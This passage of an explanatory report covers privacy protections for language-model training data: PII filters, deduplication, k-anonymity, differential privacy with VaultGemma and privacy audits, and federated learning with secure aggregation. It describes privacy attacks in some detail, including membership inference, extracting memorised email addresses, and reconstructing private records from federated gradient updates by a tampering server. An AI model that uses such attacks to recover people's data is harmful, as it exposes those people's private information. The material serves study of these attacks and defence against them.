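| Privacy Filter | Financial documents in English | 64% | 49% | Uppala |
| Presidio | Maths tutoring sessions | 25% | 75% | *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* |
| Presidio | Mixture of public datasets | 15% | 13% | *PIIBench* |

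Some of these errors are mistakes in the tests. The medical dataset labels only details about the person asking, so a filter that correctly masks a doctor's phone number gets a lower precision score. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, found that another popular dataset labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, though nothing in the sentence suggests a passport. They had a language model relabel the data under stricter definitions. With the same output, their detector's recall for driving licence numbers rose from 31 per cent on the old labels to 91 per cent on the new ones. Buyers therefore learn little from a vendor's recall figure unless they know what the test counted. Most of these tests also use invented text.

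Pattern-based detection has particular trouble finding the most sensitive facts. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Presidio found 7 per cent of the high-sensitivity items, which include health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth. Two large language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 74 and 77 per cent. Running models of that size over a whole web crawl would be very expensive, so Hsu and Berlin propose running a small detector on all the text and more expensive checks only on what it flags.

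Even a good filter leaves a lot behind at web scale. As an illustration, suppose 10 million documents contain one phone number each:

numbers left = 10,000,000 × (1 − recall)

A filter that catches 95 per cent of 10 million phone numbers leaves 500,000 behind. If only half of the strings it deletes are phone numbers, it also deletes 9.5 million harmless strings, such as order numbers. A second filter with the same recall would cut the remainder to 25,000 if its misses were independent of the first one's, but filters tend to miss the same unusual formats. Filters also miss some groups of people more than others. For three types of number, Hsu and Berlin's detector found every labelled example in English but about 65 per cent in Hindi and Telugu.

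CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images. Its curators ran a face detector that finds about 91 per cent of faces, so that users' download software would blur them. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) estimate that the detector missed at least 100 million real faces. They also found credit card and passport numbers in the collection, and estimate that at least 136,000 images show résumés.

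Even a filter that caught all the personal information it was designed to find would leave details in a forum post, such as a late tram, a nursing course and a due date, that a model can use to work out who wrote it. De Bourcy and colleagues say their filter often preserves such context by design, and warn that the filter does not guarantee anonymity.

### Duplicates, codes and groups

Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, so developers also remove duplicates. Deduplication software computes a short fingerprint of each document or passage and keeps only one copy when fingerprints match. To catch near-copies, it checks how many short runs of words two documents share.

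Removing duplicates from training data doesn't protect text that occurs only once. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and other models on text in which every email address appeared exactly once, and still extracted some of the addresses. They also found 177 cases in which an address became extractable only after the model had trained on later text. When they removed the later passages that contained matching names and repeated the training, all but 10 of these cases disappeared. Passages about other people called John had apparently made one John's address extractable, and a search for duplicates would not have flagged those passages.

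Pseudonymisation replaces a patient's name with the same code everywhere, so researchers can follow her over time without seeing her name. Outsiders must not be able to recompute the code. If a clinic made its codes by running ten-digit phone numbers through a public scrambling function, anyone could scramble all ten billion possible numbers and look up the matches. In free text, software can substitute realistic false names, but only for the names it detects. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) notes that every substitution method it tested was limited by the detector's recall, the share of personal details it finds. The rest of the record is unchanged, so a rare illness or an unusual job can still identify the patient.

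k-anonymity deals with some of those remaining clues. Latanya Sweeney, who showed how few facts single out most Americans, helped to develop it. The data holder first chooses the quasi-identifiers, the columns that an outsider might already know. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of their values appears in at least k rows. To achieve this, the holder makes values less exact or deletes rows. The invented table below is 3-anonymous once the clinic publishes only the last two columns.

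| Age and postcode (not published) | Published age and postcode | Published condition |
|---|---|---|
| 31, 9021 | 30–39, 90xx | Depression |
| 34, 9025 | 30–39, 90xx | Depression |
| 38, 9047 | 30–39, 90xx | Depression |
| 52, 9113 | 50–59, 91xx | Asthma |
| 55, 9120 | 50–59, 91xx | Diabetes |
| 57, 9188 | 50–59, 91xx | Depression |

A neighbour who knows that a 34-year-old woman from postcode 9025 is in the table can't tell which row is hers. But everyone in her group has depression, so the neighbour learns that she does too. A stricter rule, l-diversity, requires each group to include several different conditions. That still fails if a pharmacy publishes its own table that includes her, and her groups in the two tables have only one condition in common. The method also needs a short list of quasi-identifiers, such as age and postcode. In a forum post almost any phrase could be one, and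 blurring them all would leave almost nothing to train on.

### Synthetic data and deletion dates

Synthetic data are artificial records meant to resemble real ones. A program can fill templates with invented names, which reveals nobody's details but produces rather monotonous text. For more realistic data, a developer can train a generator on real records and sample new ones from it. The generator is a model, so it can memorise a real record, such as a patient's message, and reproduce it in the synthetic data.

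Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the output of a computation. Developers can apply it to a model that generates artificial messages by adding carefully measured noise during training. The same guarantee then covers any number of messages sampled from the generator, and any model trained on those messages alone. But it protects only the records used in the noisy training step. If the generator started as an ordinary language model, it may still repeat someone's phone number from its pre-training data. The noise also hides patterns that depend on very few people, so a health agency looking for a rare side effect in pregnancy could miss it.

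Retention limits shorten the time in which personal data can leak. A message may exist in the raw download, the cleaned version, the backups and the engineers' test files, and each copy needs its own deletion date. The limits work only on copies the developer controls. Users had already downloaded the CommonPool dataset and its smaller versions about 2.2 million times when Hong and colleagues audited it. Deleting training data also doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it. After destroying the training set, the developer can no longer check whether a particular person was in it.

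### Necessary for what?

All these steps depend on someone being able to say which data are necessary. A company that builds an appointment assistant can do this, but the developer of a general-purpose model may argue that any page might be necessary because the model's purpose is to answer questions about anything.

Developers can test whether they need disputed data by training one model with it and one without. Fan and colleagues did this with models of 1.5 billion parameters. The average score on ten tests of general knowledge was 42.5 per cent with all the data and 42.8 per cent without pages whose owners refused crawling. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well gave 42.6 per cent. However, the models knew less about medicine when the excluded pages included those of major health and biomedical publishers. CommonPool's curators likewise found that blurring faces had little effect on performance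 in their tests.

These models were small, and Fan and colleagues removed pages based on who published them, not on whether they contained personal data. Average scores can also hide the loss of rare knowledge. Some theoretical work suggests that a model has to memorise unusual examples to be accurate on unusual cases. So the developer's argument has some force for a forum post about stopping an antidepressant, since such posts teach a model how people describe withdrawal, but almost none for the phone number under the post.

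### The privacy onion effect

Deleting only the records that a model exposes most can protect the remaining records far less than expected. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on a standard set of 50,000 labelled images. With a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, their membership inference attack detected 1.5 per cent of the training images. When they set aside the 5,000 most exposed images without retraining the model, the attack detected only 0.1 per cent of the rest. When they deleted those 5,000 and retrained, it detected 0.6 per cent of the remaining images. Accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

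The researchers ruled out chance, duplicates and the smaller size of the dataset. They think the most likely explanation is that having unusual records in the dataset keeps the model from memorising slightly less unusual ones. For example, if the only two photographs of frogs on snow are removed, a frog on sand may become the oddest frog in the set, and the model then has to memorise it.

Removing some people's data from a language model's training set can expose other people's data. *What can we learn from Data Leakage and Unlearning for Law?* (2023) reports that after researchers removed 44 extracted email addresses from GPT-2's fine-tuning data and trained the model again, 20 others became extractable, all belonging to people whom the first test had found safe. Borkar and colleagues needed four rounds of removal before the same prompts produced no more addresses, and different prompts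 might have produced others.

Removing a whole category of personal data works better than removing one person's data at a time. When Borkar and colleagues halved the number of email addresses in the fine-tuning data, the number they could extract from the model fell from 283 to 57. A developer that doesn't need email addresses should therefore try to exclude all of them from the start, and should repeat its leak tests whenever it removes someone's data.

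## How does differential privacy protect one person's data, and what does it cost?

Deleting one person's data can expose someone else's. Differential privacy (DP) instead keeps every record and uses random noise to limit each one's influence on the result.

### The definition

Suppose a clinic wants to publish how many of its patients take an antidepressant. The true figure is 412 with one patient in the records and 411 without her. Someone who knows which of the other patients take an antidepressant could work out from the exact figure that she does too. If the clinic adds a random number, usually between −3 and 3, before publishing, then a result of 413 could easily have come from either total.

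Cynthia Dwork and colleagues made this idea exact in 2006. A procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

For a language model, A is the whole training process, including its random choices. D contains the patient's message and D′ does not. S could be the set of models that complete "I have stopped taking my" with "sertraline". If training without her message has a 1 per cent chance of producing such a model, adding her message can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 per cent, plus delta, when epsilon is 2. The inequality also holds with the two datasets swapped.

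Epsilon therefore limits what anyone can learn from the model about whether her message was in the training data. Ignoring delta, the model can raise the odds of any suspicion about this by at most a factor of e^ε. At an epsilon of 2, that factor is about 7.4, so someone who starts with a 50 per cent suspicion (odds of 1 to 1) can become at most about 88 per cent sure (odds of 7.4 to 1).

| Epsilon | Odds can rise by a factor of | A 50% suspicion can reach | A 1% suspicion can reach |
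|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | Over 99.99% | 99.99% |

Delta allows for a small probability that this limit fails. Delta has to be tiny, because a procedure that published each record in full with probability delta would still satisfy the definition. With a million records and a delta of one in a thousand, that procedure would expose about a thousand people. Developers commonly set delta near one divided by the number of records.

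Differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever an attacker already knows. A neighbour can defeat k-anonymity by combining the clinic's table with a pharmacy's, but if the clinic and the pharmacy had both used differential privacy, the combined epsilon would be at most the sum of the two. The limit also covers anything anyone later does with the model, however many questions they ask it.

Differential privacy (DP) does not stop attribute inference. Its guarantee is based on comparing a model trained with a person's record to one trained without it, and both can learn the general patterns that let a model guess where someone lives from their forum posts. This is how DP is meant to work. In a talk on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), Near, Darais and colleagues described revealing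 useful information about the population as part of what a privacy-preserving analysis does. Using DP in training also does not protect prompts or the operator's logs.

### Training with noise

Nobody can add noise to a neural network as simply as to a patient count, because it is hard to calculate how far one record might move the finished weights. Martín Abadi and colleagues got round this in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) by limiting each record's influence on every training step. Their method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), repeats these steps:

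1. Choose a batch of examples at random. In the usual version, each example has the same small chance of selection, independently of the others.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example. Ordinary training needs only the average.
3. Clip each gradient, which means shrinking it to a maximum length C if it is longer.
4. Add the clipped gradients together, add random noise from a bell curve to every entry of the total, and divide by the batch size. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
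5. Use the noisy average to update the weights, as in ordinary training.
6. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the chosen epsilon.

For a gradient g with length ‖g‖, clipping gives

clipped gradient = g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C)

In a model with two weights and a length limit of C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so it is scaled down to (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction but length 1. The gradient (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so it stays the same. However unusual the patient's message is, it can shift the batch total by at most 1, and the developer knows how much noise will hide a shift of that size.

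The last step, privacy accounting, largely determines whether the method is usable. If each of 100,000 training steps had an epsilon of 0.001, simple addition would give a total of 100, which is too high for a useful privacy guarantee. Abadi and colleagues introduced a tighter calculation, the moments accountant. Because the noise makes some steps reveal more than average and others less, the total under this calculation grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Random batches also lower the total, since an attacker doesn't know which steps used a given message.

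### VaultGemma and the unit of privacy

VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google released in September 2025, is the largest public test of this method. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), it was then the largest open-weight model trained with DP from the start. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes it as the first such model with a billion parameters. Nobody appears to have released a larger one by early December 2026.

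Google trained VaultGemma on the same 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text as its earlier model Gemma 2 27B. The team cut the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens, shorter than usual, to save computation for larger batches. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 sequences per batch. At that rate, each sequence took part in roughly four steps. With a noise multiplier of 0.614, the final guarantee is an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. It covers the model's weights but not its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and which Google had built earlier without DP.

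That epsilon applies to one sequence, which is called the unit of privacy. Sinha and McKenna (2025), of Google, explain in a blog post that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", but it can generally supply a fact that occurs in many. Sequences don't correspond to individual people, because Google split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together. One sequence may therefore contain several people's words, and a person who posts often may appear in hundreds.

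Copies weaken the guarantee further. Google sampled its better sources more heavily, so a document could enter the training data up to seven times, although for most sources it was fewer than three. The guarantee applies to each copy separately. The standard bound for a group multiplies epsilon by the number of copies, so for a sequence that appears seven times, epsilon rises to 14 and delta to about 2 in 100,000. An epsilon of 14 guarantees almost nothing, because it would allow a 1 per cent suspicion to become near certainty. The real leakage may be far smaller, since 14 is an upper limit, but removing duplicates is still worthwhile when using DP.

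Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user would be better wherever developers know whose data is whose, as they do with a phone keyboard or a clinic's messages. To do this, the developer combines all of a patient's data into a single gradient before clipping it. For a patient who has written 30 messages, an epsilon of 2 per patient is much stronger than an epsilon of 2 per message, which would give a group bound of 60 across all her messages.

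Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without DP, and with the largest GPT-2 model, released in 2019. The table shows three of the test scores as percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

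The technical report says VaultGemma performs about as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier. That is somewhat generous, because GPT-2 was six years old and clearly better on the HellaSwag benchmark. But differential privacy doesn't explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, which also benefited from a newer training recipe.

The team also ran the standard 50-token memorisation test on about a million training passages. VaultGemma reproduced none of them, even when the team counted near-copies that differed by up to 10 per cent. Every Gemma model trained without DP reproduced some passages.

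### Why private models are small

DP-SGD adds noise to the gradient for every weight, so the total noise grows with the size of the model. With a billion weights and a noise multiplier of 0.614, the noise in one step has a length of about 0.614 × √1,000,000,000 ≈ 19,400, in units of C, the maximum length of one example's clipped gradient. The clipped gradients in a batch of 1,000 examples add up to a length of at most 1,000, far less than the noise. In a batch of 518,000, the maximum is 518,000, so their sum could exceed the noise.

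McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, studied how a developer should balance these quantities. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, using 18 different noise levels, and fitted curves that predict the loss for other combinations of model size, batch size and training length. They assumed that each person contributes one sequence to the training data.

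The best model under DP was far smaller than developers would normally choose. For training that uses 10²² arithmetic operations, ordinary scaling laws imply a model with about 10 billion parameters, while McKenna and colleagues recommend about 100 million, trained on much larger batches. Their configurations needed 5 to 100 times less computation than common alternatives to reach similar quality and privacy.

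More computing power also stops helping at some point. With data from 100 million people and an epsilon of 1, the loss barely improved beyond about 10²⁰ operations, when the best model had 114 million parameters. To improve it further, the developer would need data from more people or a weaker privacy guarantee. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, an epsilon of about 10 and 10²³ operations. Without DP, a developer could train a model of about 20 billion parameters on 2 billion examples.

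These results create some tension with data minimisation, because under DP, protecting each person better without making the model worse requires collecting data from more people. A hospital with 50,000 patients cannot train a general language model from scratch with DP, so its realistic option is to fine-tune an existing model.

### Lost accuracy, lost facts and small groups

Fine-tuning with DP also has a drawback. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four small models on several tasks, both without DP and with DP at an epsilon of 5. One task was to sort news stories into four topics. Another was to classify whether one sentence follows from a second, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

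| Model | News topics, no DP | News topics, DP | Sentence pairs, no DP | Sentence pairs, DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy in both stages, did no better than guessing on the sentence pairs. A well-tuned project would probably see smaller losses. Noor and colleagues used the same settings throughout so that the results would be comparable, and those settings included batches of 64, which are very small for differential privacy.

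Accuracy on such tasks can hide another problem, which is that DP may make models state more falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI and 231 about science that GPT-J could not have seen before. Each model then wrote articles from their titles alone. A separate language model split these into single claims and checked them against the real articles. The FactScore is the percentage of claims that passed.

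| GPT-J version | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned with epsilon 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned with epsilon 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score on AI articles by 4.8 points. With differential privacy, only 0.9 points of that gain remained at an epsilon of 16, and none at 8. The drop at 16 was not statistically significant for the AI articles, though the other drops were. Human raters found the same pattern, judging 51 per cent of claims in the higher-scoring AI articles true without differential privacy and 43 per cent at an epsilon of 16.

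DP is supposed to cause some of this loss, since a model that learned a fact from a single article would be showing the influence of one record. But when the models had failed to learn a fact, they wrote something else instead of leaving it out. Ramesh and colleagues found that DP training spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words, which makes wrong words more likely. A clinical assistant that has not learned the dose of a rarely used drug may state a wrong one.

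VaultGemma had the same weakness. It scored 39.5 on the science articles, against 50.4 for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1, although it predates those articles.

DP-SGD also reduces accuracy most for people who are under-represented in the training data, as Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2019. A model that classified faces by gender, for example, lost more accuracy on Black faces than on white ones. Clipping is part of the reason. Suppose a batch contains 990 people whom the model already handles well, each with a gradient of length 1, and 10 people from a minority whom it handles badly, each with a gradient of length 5. Before clipping, the minority contributes 50 of the 1,040 units of total gradient length, or nearly 5 per cent. Clipping with C = 1 shortens their gradients to length 1, so the minority contributes only 10 of 1,000 units, or 1 per cent, and the added noise then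 hides much of that contribution.

A higher clipping limit would preserve more of the minority's influence but would also require more noise. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) proposes adjusting the clipping for each group. The developer then has to know who belongs to which group, which may mean collecting special category data such as ethnicity. Starting from a strong pre-trained model may avoid the problem in some cases. Leonard Berrada and colleagues reported in 2023 that their medical image classifiers, fine-tuned with DP, showed no larger gaps between demographic groups than classifiers trained without it.

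### Testing the guarantee with attacks

The privacy guarantee expressed by epsilon holds only if the proof is correct and the software implements it correctly. Near and colleagues warn of "privacy hazards", common mistakes developers make when turning the mathematics into a working system. A controller that relies on DP must be able to demonstrate that it protects people, whether or not DP also makes the model legally anonymous. Researchers therefore attack their own models, a practice they call privacy auditing. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes the aim of auditing as finding out how far real implementations meet their theoretical guarantees.

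Early audits trained the same model many times. Thomas Steinke and colleagues introduced a cheaper method in 2023 that needs only one training run, which *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) sets out. The auditor writes a large set of artificial records, called canaries, and adds a random selection of them to the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were included, skipping any that are too uncertain. Ignoring delta, the expected share of correct guesses cannot exceed

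e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

For an epsilon of 1, this limit is 73 per cent. An auditor who got 90 out of 100 right would have strong evidence of a mistake, because that score corresponds to an epsilon of at least ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2, before allowing for luck.

A low audit score doesn't confirm a claimed epsilon, although a high one can disprove it. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports audits of image classifiers trained with a theoretical epsilon of 8. With randomly chosen canaries, one audit could show only that epsilon was at least 0.148. Optimised canaries raised that lower bound to 0.392. The real leakage may be well below the theoretical limit, which allows for an attacker who watches every training step, or the attacks used in these audits may be weak.

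Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, show that a weak audit can be misleading. They fine-tuned a small Gemma model on the Enron emails with so little noise that the formal guarantee was meaningless. Several established types of canary, including random words, real emails and invented personal details in a fixed template, revealed no worrying leak, but canaries written by a language model adjusted to make unusual word choices more likely did reveal one. They conclude that passing an audit is necessary but often not enough.

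Results with a reasonable amount of noise are more encouraging. Noor and colleagues inserted email addresses and phone numbers into their fine-tuning data between 1 and 50 times each, then prompted the models with the text that came before each one. Without DP, Llama reproduced 16 per cent of the items that had appeared 5 times and 95 per cent of those that had appeared 20 times. Clipping without noise delayed the leak for some models but did not prevent it, and Llama still reproduced every item that had appeared 50 times. With DP at an epsilon of 5, the four models reproduced no items in 9,600 tests. Ten more attempts on each item, with random word choice, also recovered nothing.

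That is far better than the proof guarantees, since the group bound for 50 copies at an epsilon of 5 is 250. But the noise that hides a repeated phone number also keeps the model from learning repeated facts. In a small experiment with GPT-2, Ramesh and colleagues found that at an epsilon of 13 or less, the model failed to learn invented facts that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data.

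Membership inference is a more sensitive test than extraction. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) ran a membership inference attack with one reference model on models they had fine-tuned with DP. Without DP, the attack was almost perfect. At an epsilon of 8, its average AUC (where 0.5 is random guessing) was 0.78 for fine-tuning data that resembled the pre-training data and 0.73 for data that did not.

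From this, Marek and colleagues conclude that the same epsilon protects people less when their data resemble the pre-training data. The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, because the whole difference comes from one of the two unfamiliar datasets. The attack's AUC was 0.67 on German Wikipedia articles but 0.78 on English chat conversations. At an epsilon of 0.1, a correct guarantee would limit the expected AUC to about 0.525 if members and non-members were chosen at random and the attacker had no other clue to which were which, but the reported averages were 0.64 and 0.61. Either the implementation was faulty or the attack picked up something other than the training's effect on the model, such as a difference between the member and non-member records. A simpler attack scored 0.51 in both cases.

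### Can a model be private if only its fine-tuning was?

Most developers who use DP apply it only to fine-tuning, because starting with an ordinary pre-trained model greatly reduces the loss of accuracy. In *Position*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) give results for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test with 1,000 kinds of object. A model trained from scratch at an epsilon of 8 was right 39 per cent of the time. A model pre-trained on 4 billion web images without DP, then fine-tuned at an epsilon of 1, reached 87 per cent.

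Tramèr and colleagues object to calling such a model private, because the guarantee covers the fine-tuning data but not the people in the pre-training data. The web pages used for pre-training contain details that people posted for a limited purpose, such as a researcher's phone number on a paper, or that others posted without asking them. If the model reveals that number, its developer can only explain that the number was not in the data considered worth protecting. Tramèr and colleagues fear that such cases would damage trust in differential privacy where it does work, as in censuses.

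They also doubt that the results carry over to sensitive data. Researchers often test private fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, after pre-training on ImageNet, which includes all ten of CIFAR-10's categories. The model then has little left to learn from the private data. Medical records may be much less similar to data on the web. The best pre-trained models are also usually too large to run on a phone, so using them means sending private data to somebody else's servers.

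The argument for private fine-tuning is that it protects data a company has promised to keep confidential, with trade-offs the company can accept. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents Google's tools for this and defines the threat narrowly, as the extraction of a specific fine-tuning dataset. A clinic could honestly tell its patients that an assistant was fine-tuned on their messages with an epsilon of 2 per patient, but calling the assistant "a private model" would be misleading. The VaultGemma team agrees that such labels can create a false sense of security.

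Ramesh and colleagues found support for that criticism when they tested GPT-J on Wikipedia articles from its original training data. There was no significant difference between the versions fine-tuned with and without DP. The noise had left the model's earlier knowledge intact, so a phone number memorised in pre-training would probably survive too.

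## Can a model be trained without gathering the data in one place?

Differential privacy limits what a finished model reveals about one person, but somebody usually has to collect everyone's records before training. In federated learning, each phone or hospital keeps its records, trains a copy of the model on them, and sends back only the result, called an update.

### One round of federated averaging

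The method comes from Google. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to train on photos and on "everything they type on their mobile keyboard", which for many users includes passwords. Their algorithm, federated averaging, repeats four steps:

1. The server picks a random group of devices, called clients, and sends them the current model.
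2. Each client trains the model on its own data, often with several passes.
3. Each client returns its new weights.
4. The server averages the returned weights, counting clients with more data more heavily, and begins the next round with the result.

Suppose one weight starts a round at 0.50. A phone with 100 messages returns 0.60 and a phone with 300 messages returns 0.52. The new weight is

(100/400 × 0.60) + (300/400 × 0.52) = 0.54

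Averaging works because every client starts from the same model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two networks that had started from different random weights, the result was far worse than either.

Phones take part only while they are charging and on free Wi-Fi, so communication is the bottleneck. Training for longer on each phone reduced the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with FedSGD, which sends a gradient after every step. Most attacks target FedSGD.

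McMahan and colleagues argued that an update never contains more information than the data behind it and generally contains much less. They noted an exception in a footnote. In a simple model with a separate weight for each word, only the words the user typed produce a non-zero gradient, so the update reveals which words those were.

### Recovering the data from an update

Neural networks can leak data in a similar way. If a neuron in the first layer responds to only one record in the batch, the gradient for each of its weights is the matching input value multiplied by some factor. The gradient for its bias, a constant that the neuron adds, is that factor alone. If a patient's record is (34, 2, 1) and the factor is 0.5, the server receives 17, 1 and 0.5 for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Dividing the first three numbers by the last gives back the record.

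When several records activate the same neuron, the division gives only a mixture of them. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, worked around this by subtracting each recovered record from the update, which often leaves another neuron with a single record. The table shows the share of each batch that their attack recovered from a network with 1,000 first-layer neurons when the server followed the rules and only inspected the updates.

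| Data | 64 examples in the batch | 128 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| Motion-sensor records from phones | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

A server can recover more of the training data if it tampers with the model before sending it out. In one attack, the server changed the model's bias terms and recovered 98 per cent of a batch of 300 ImageNet photographs, compared with 12 per cent without tampering. The attack recovered unusual examples first, so a patient with an unusual record would probably be more exposed than others.

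The attack works only if the client sends the gradient from a single step and the model's first layer connects every input to every neuron. Many image models begin with a different kind of layer. The rule-following version of the attack was tested only on networks with fresh random weights.

A second type of attack starts with a guess at the data, computes the update that the guess would have produced, and adjusts the guess until that update matches the real one. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, found that this mostly fails on modern image models. They attacked five ImageNet models under the easiest conditions, with one image per batch. Only Swin-T revealed any recognisable structure, and adding a second image to the batch reduced the reconstruction to noise. An older design, ResNet-18, did leak data from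 batches of 16 small images, but only when its layers were in a certain order.

Valadi and colleagues conclude that reconstruction is improbable in modern image systems, while Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi say that researchers have underestimated the leakage. Both can be right, since they attacked different networks by different methods. Valadi and colleagues tested only one target image per setting and didn't give the attacker an image generator to fill in missing detail. They also warn that the small networks common in medical imaging resemble the ones they found vulnerable. Models for tables of patient records often begin with the fully connected layer that the first attack needs, so the ImageNet results are weak evidence that a hospital's data would be safe.

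### Fine-tuning language models

Text is harder to reconstruct than images because an attacker cannot adjust a word slightly. Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, use the first layer's gradient to rule out most of the vocabulary, build candidate sentences from the remaining tokens, and then choose the few sentences whose gradients add up to the one observed. They tested the attack on GPT-2, GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 8 billion parameters. In a batch of eight texts, it recovered one film review with only a repeated word and some punctuation wrong. Reconstruction got worse as batches grew, though it still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128.

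Sending all the weights of such a model from every client in every round would be very slow, so developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains small added matrices. These smaller updates still leak training data. *MineGrad* (2026) describes an attack that recovered text from the combined LoRA gradient of two users, including a message about exercising more and eating about 1,200 calories a day. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) reports a similar result for image models. With four images per batch, its technique raised the similarity between reconstructed and real images from 0.13 to 0.63, on a scale where 1 means identical. The improvement was smaller with 16 and 32 images.

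Large batches therefore help, but neither they nor running several training steps before sending the update guarantees privacy. *SPEAR++* (2025) presents an attack that handles batches ten times larger than its predecessor could, and reports that it still works against both federated averaging and differential privacy noise. A small enough epsilon for each update would still prevent reliable reconstruction, but a developer who adds some noise without calculating the guarantee may not be protecting anyone.

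### Adding up updates that nobody can read

The server needs only the total of the updates, so the clients can hide the individual ones. In secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One of them adds it and the other subtracts it. Suppose clients A, B and C hold 5, 7 and 9:

| Client | True value | Mask shared with A | Mask shared with B | Mask shared with C | Value sent |
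|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | – | +3 | −2 | 6 |
| B | 7 | −3 | – | +4 | 8 |
| C | 9 | +2 | −4 | – | 7 |
| Total | 21 | | | | 21 |

The server receives only 6, 8 and 7, but the masks cancel when it adds them, so the total is still 21. A real update has one such value for every weight. The masks come from a very large range and the arithmetic wraps around like a clock, so each masked value looks random on its own.

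If C's phone loses its connection, the server receives only 6 and 8. These add up to 14 instead of the true total for A and B, which is 12, because the masks they shared with C have not cancelled. In the standard protocol, which Keith Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, each client splits the key to its masks into pieces beforehand and gives them to the other clients. If enough clients stay connected, the server can use their pieces to rebuild C's masks and remove the extra 2.

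A dishonest server could exploit this repair. After receiving C's 7, it could pretend that C had dropped out, collect the pieces and work out the 9. Each client therefore adds a second, private mask and splits that up too. For each client, the others release the pieces for either the shared masks or the private mask, but never both.

The server's operator can still cheat in other ways. An operator who secretly runs B and C can subtract their values from 21 to get A's. Dario Pasquini and colleagues showed in 2022 that the operator can also send different models to different clients. If every model except A's is rigged to produce an update of zero, the total is A's update. Clients can guard against this by checking that they all received the same model.

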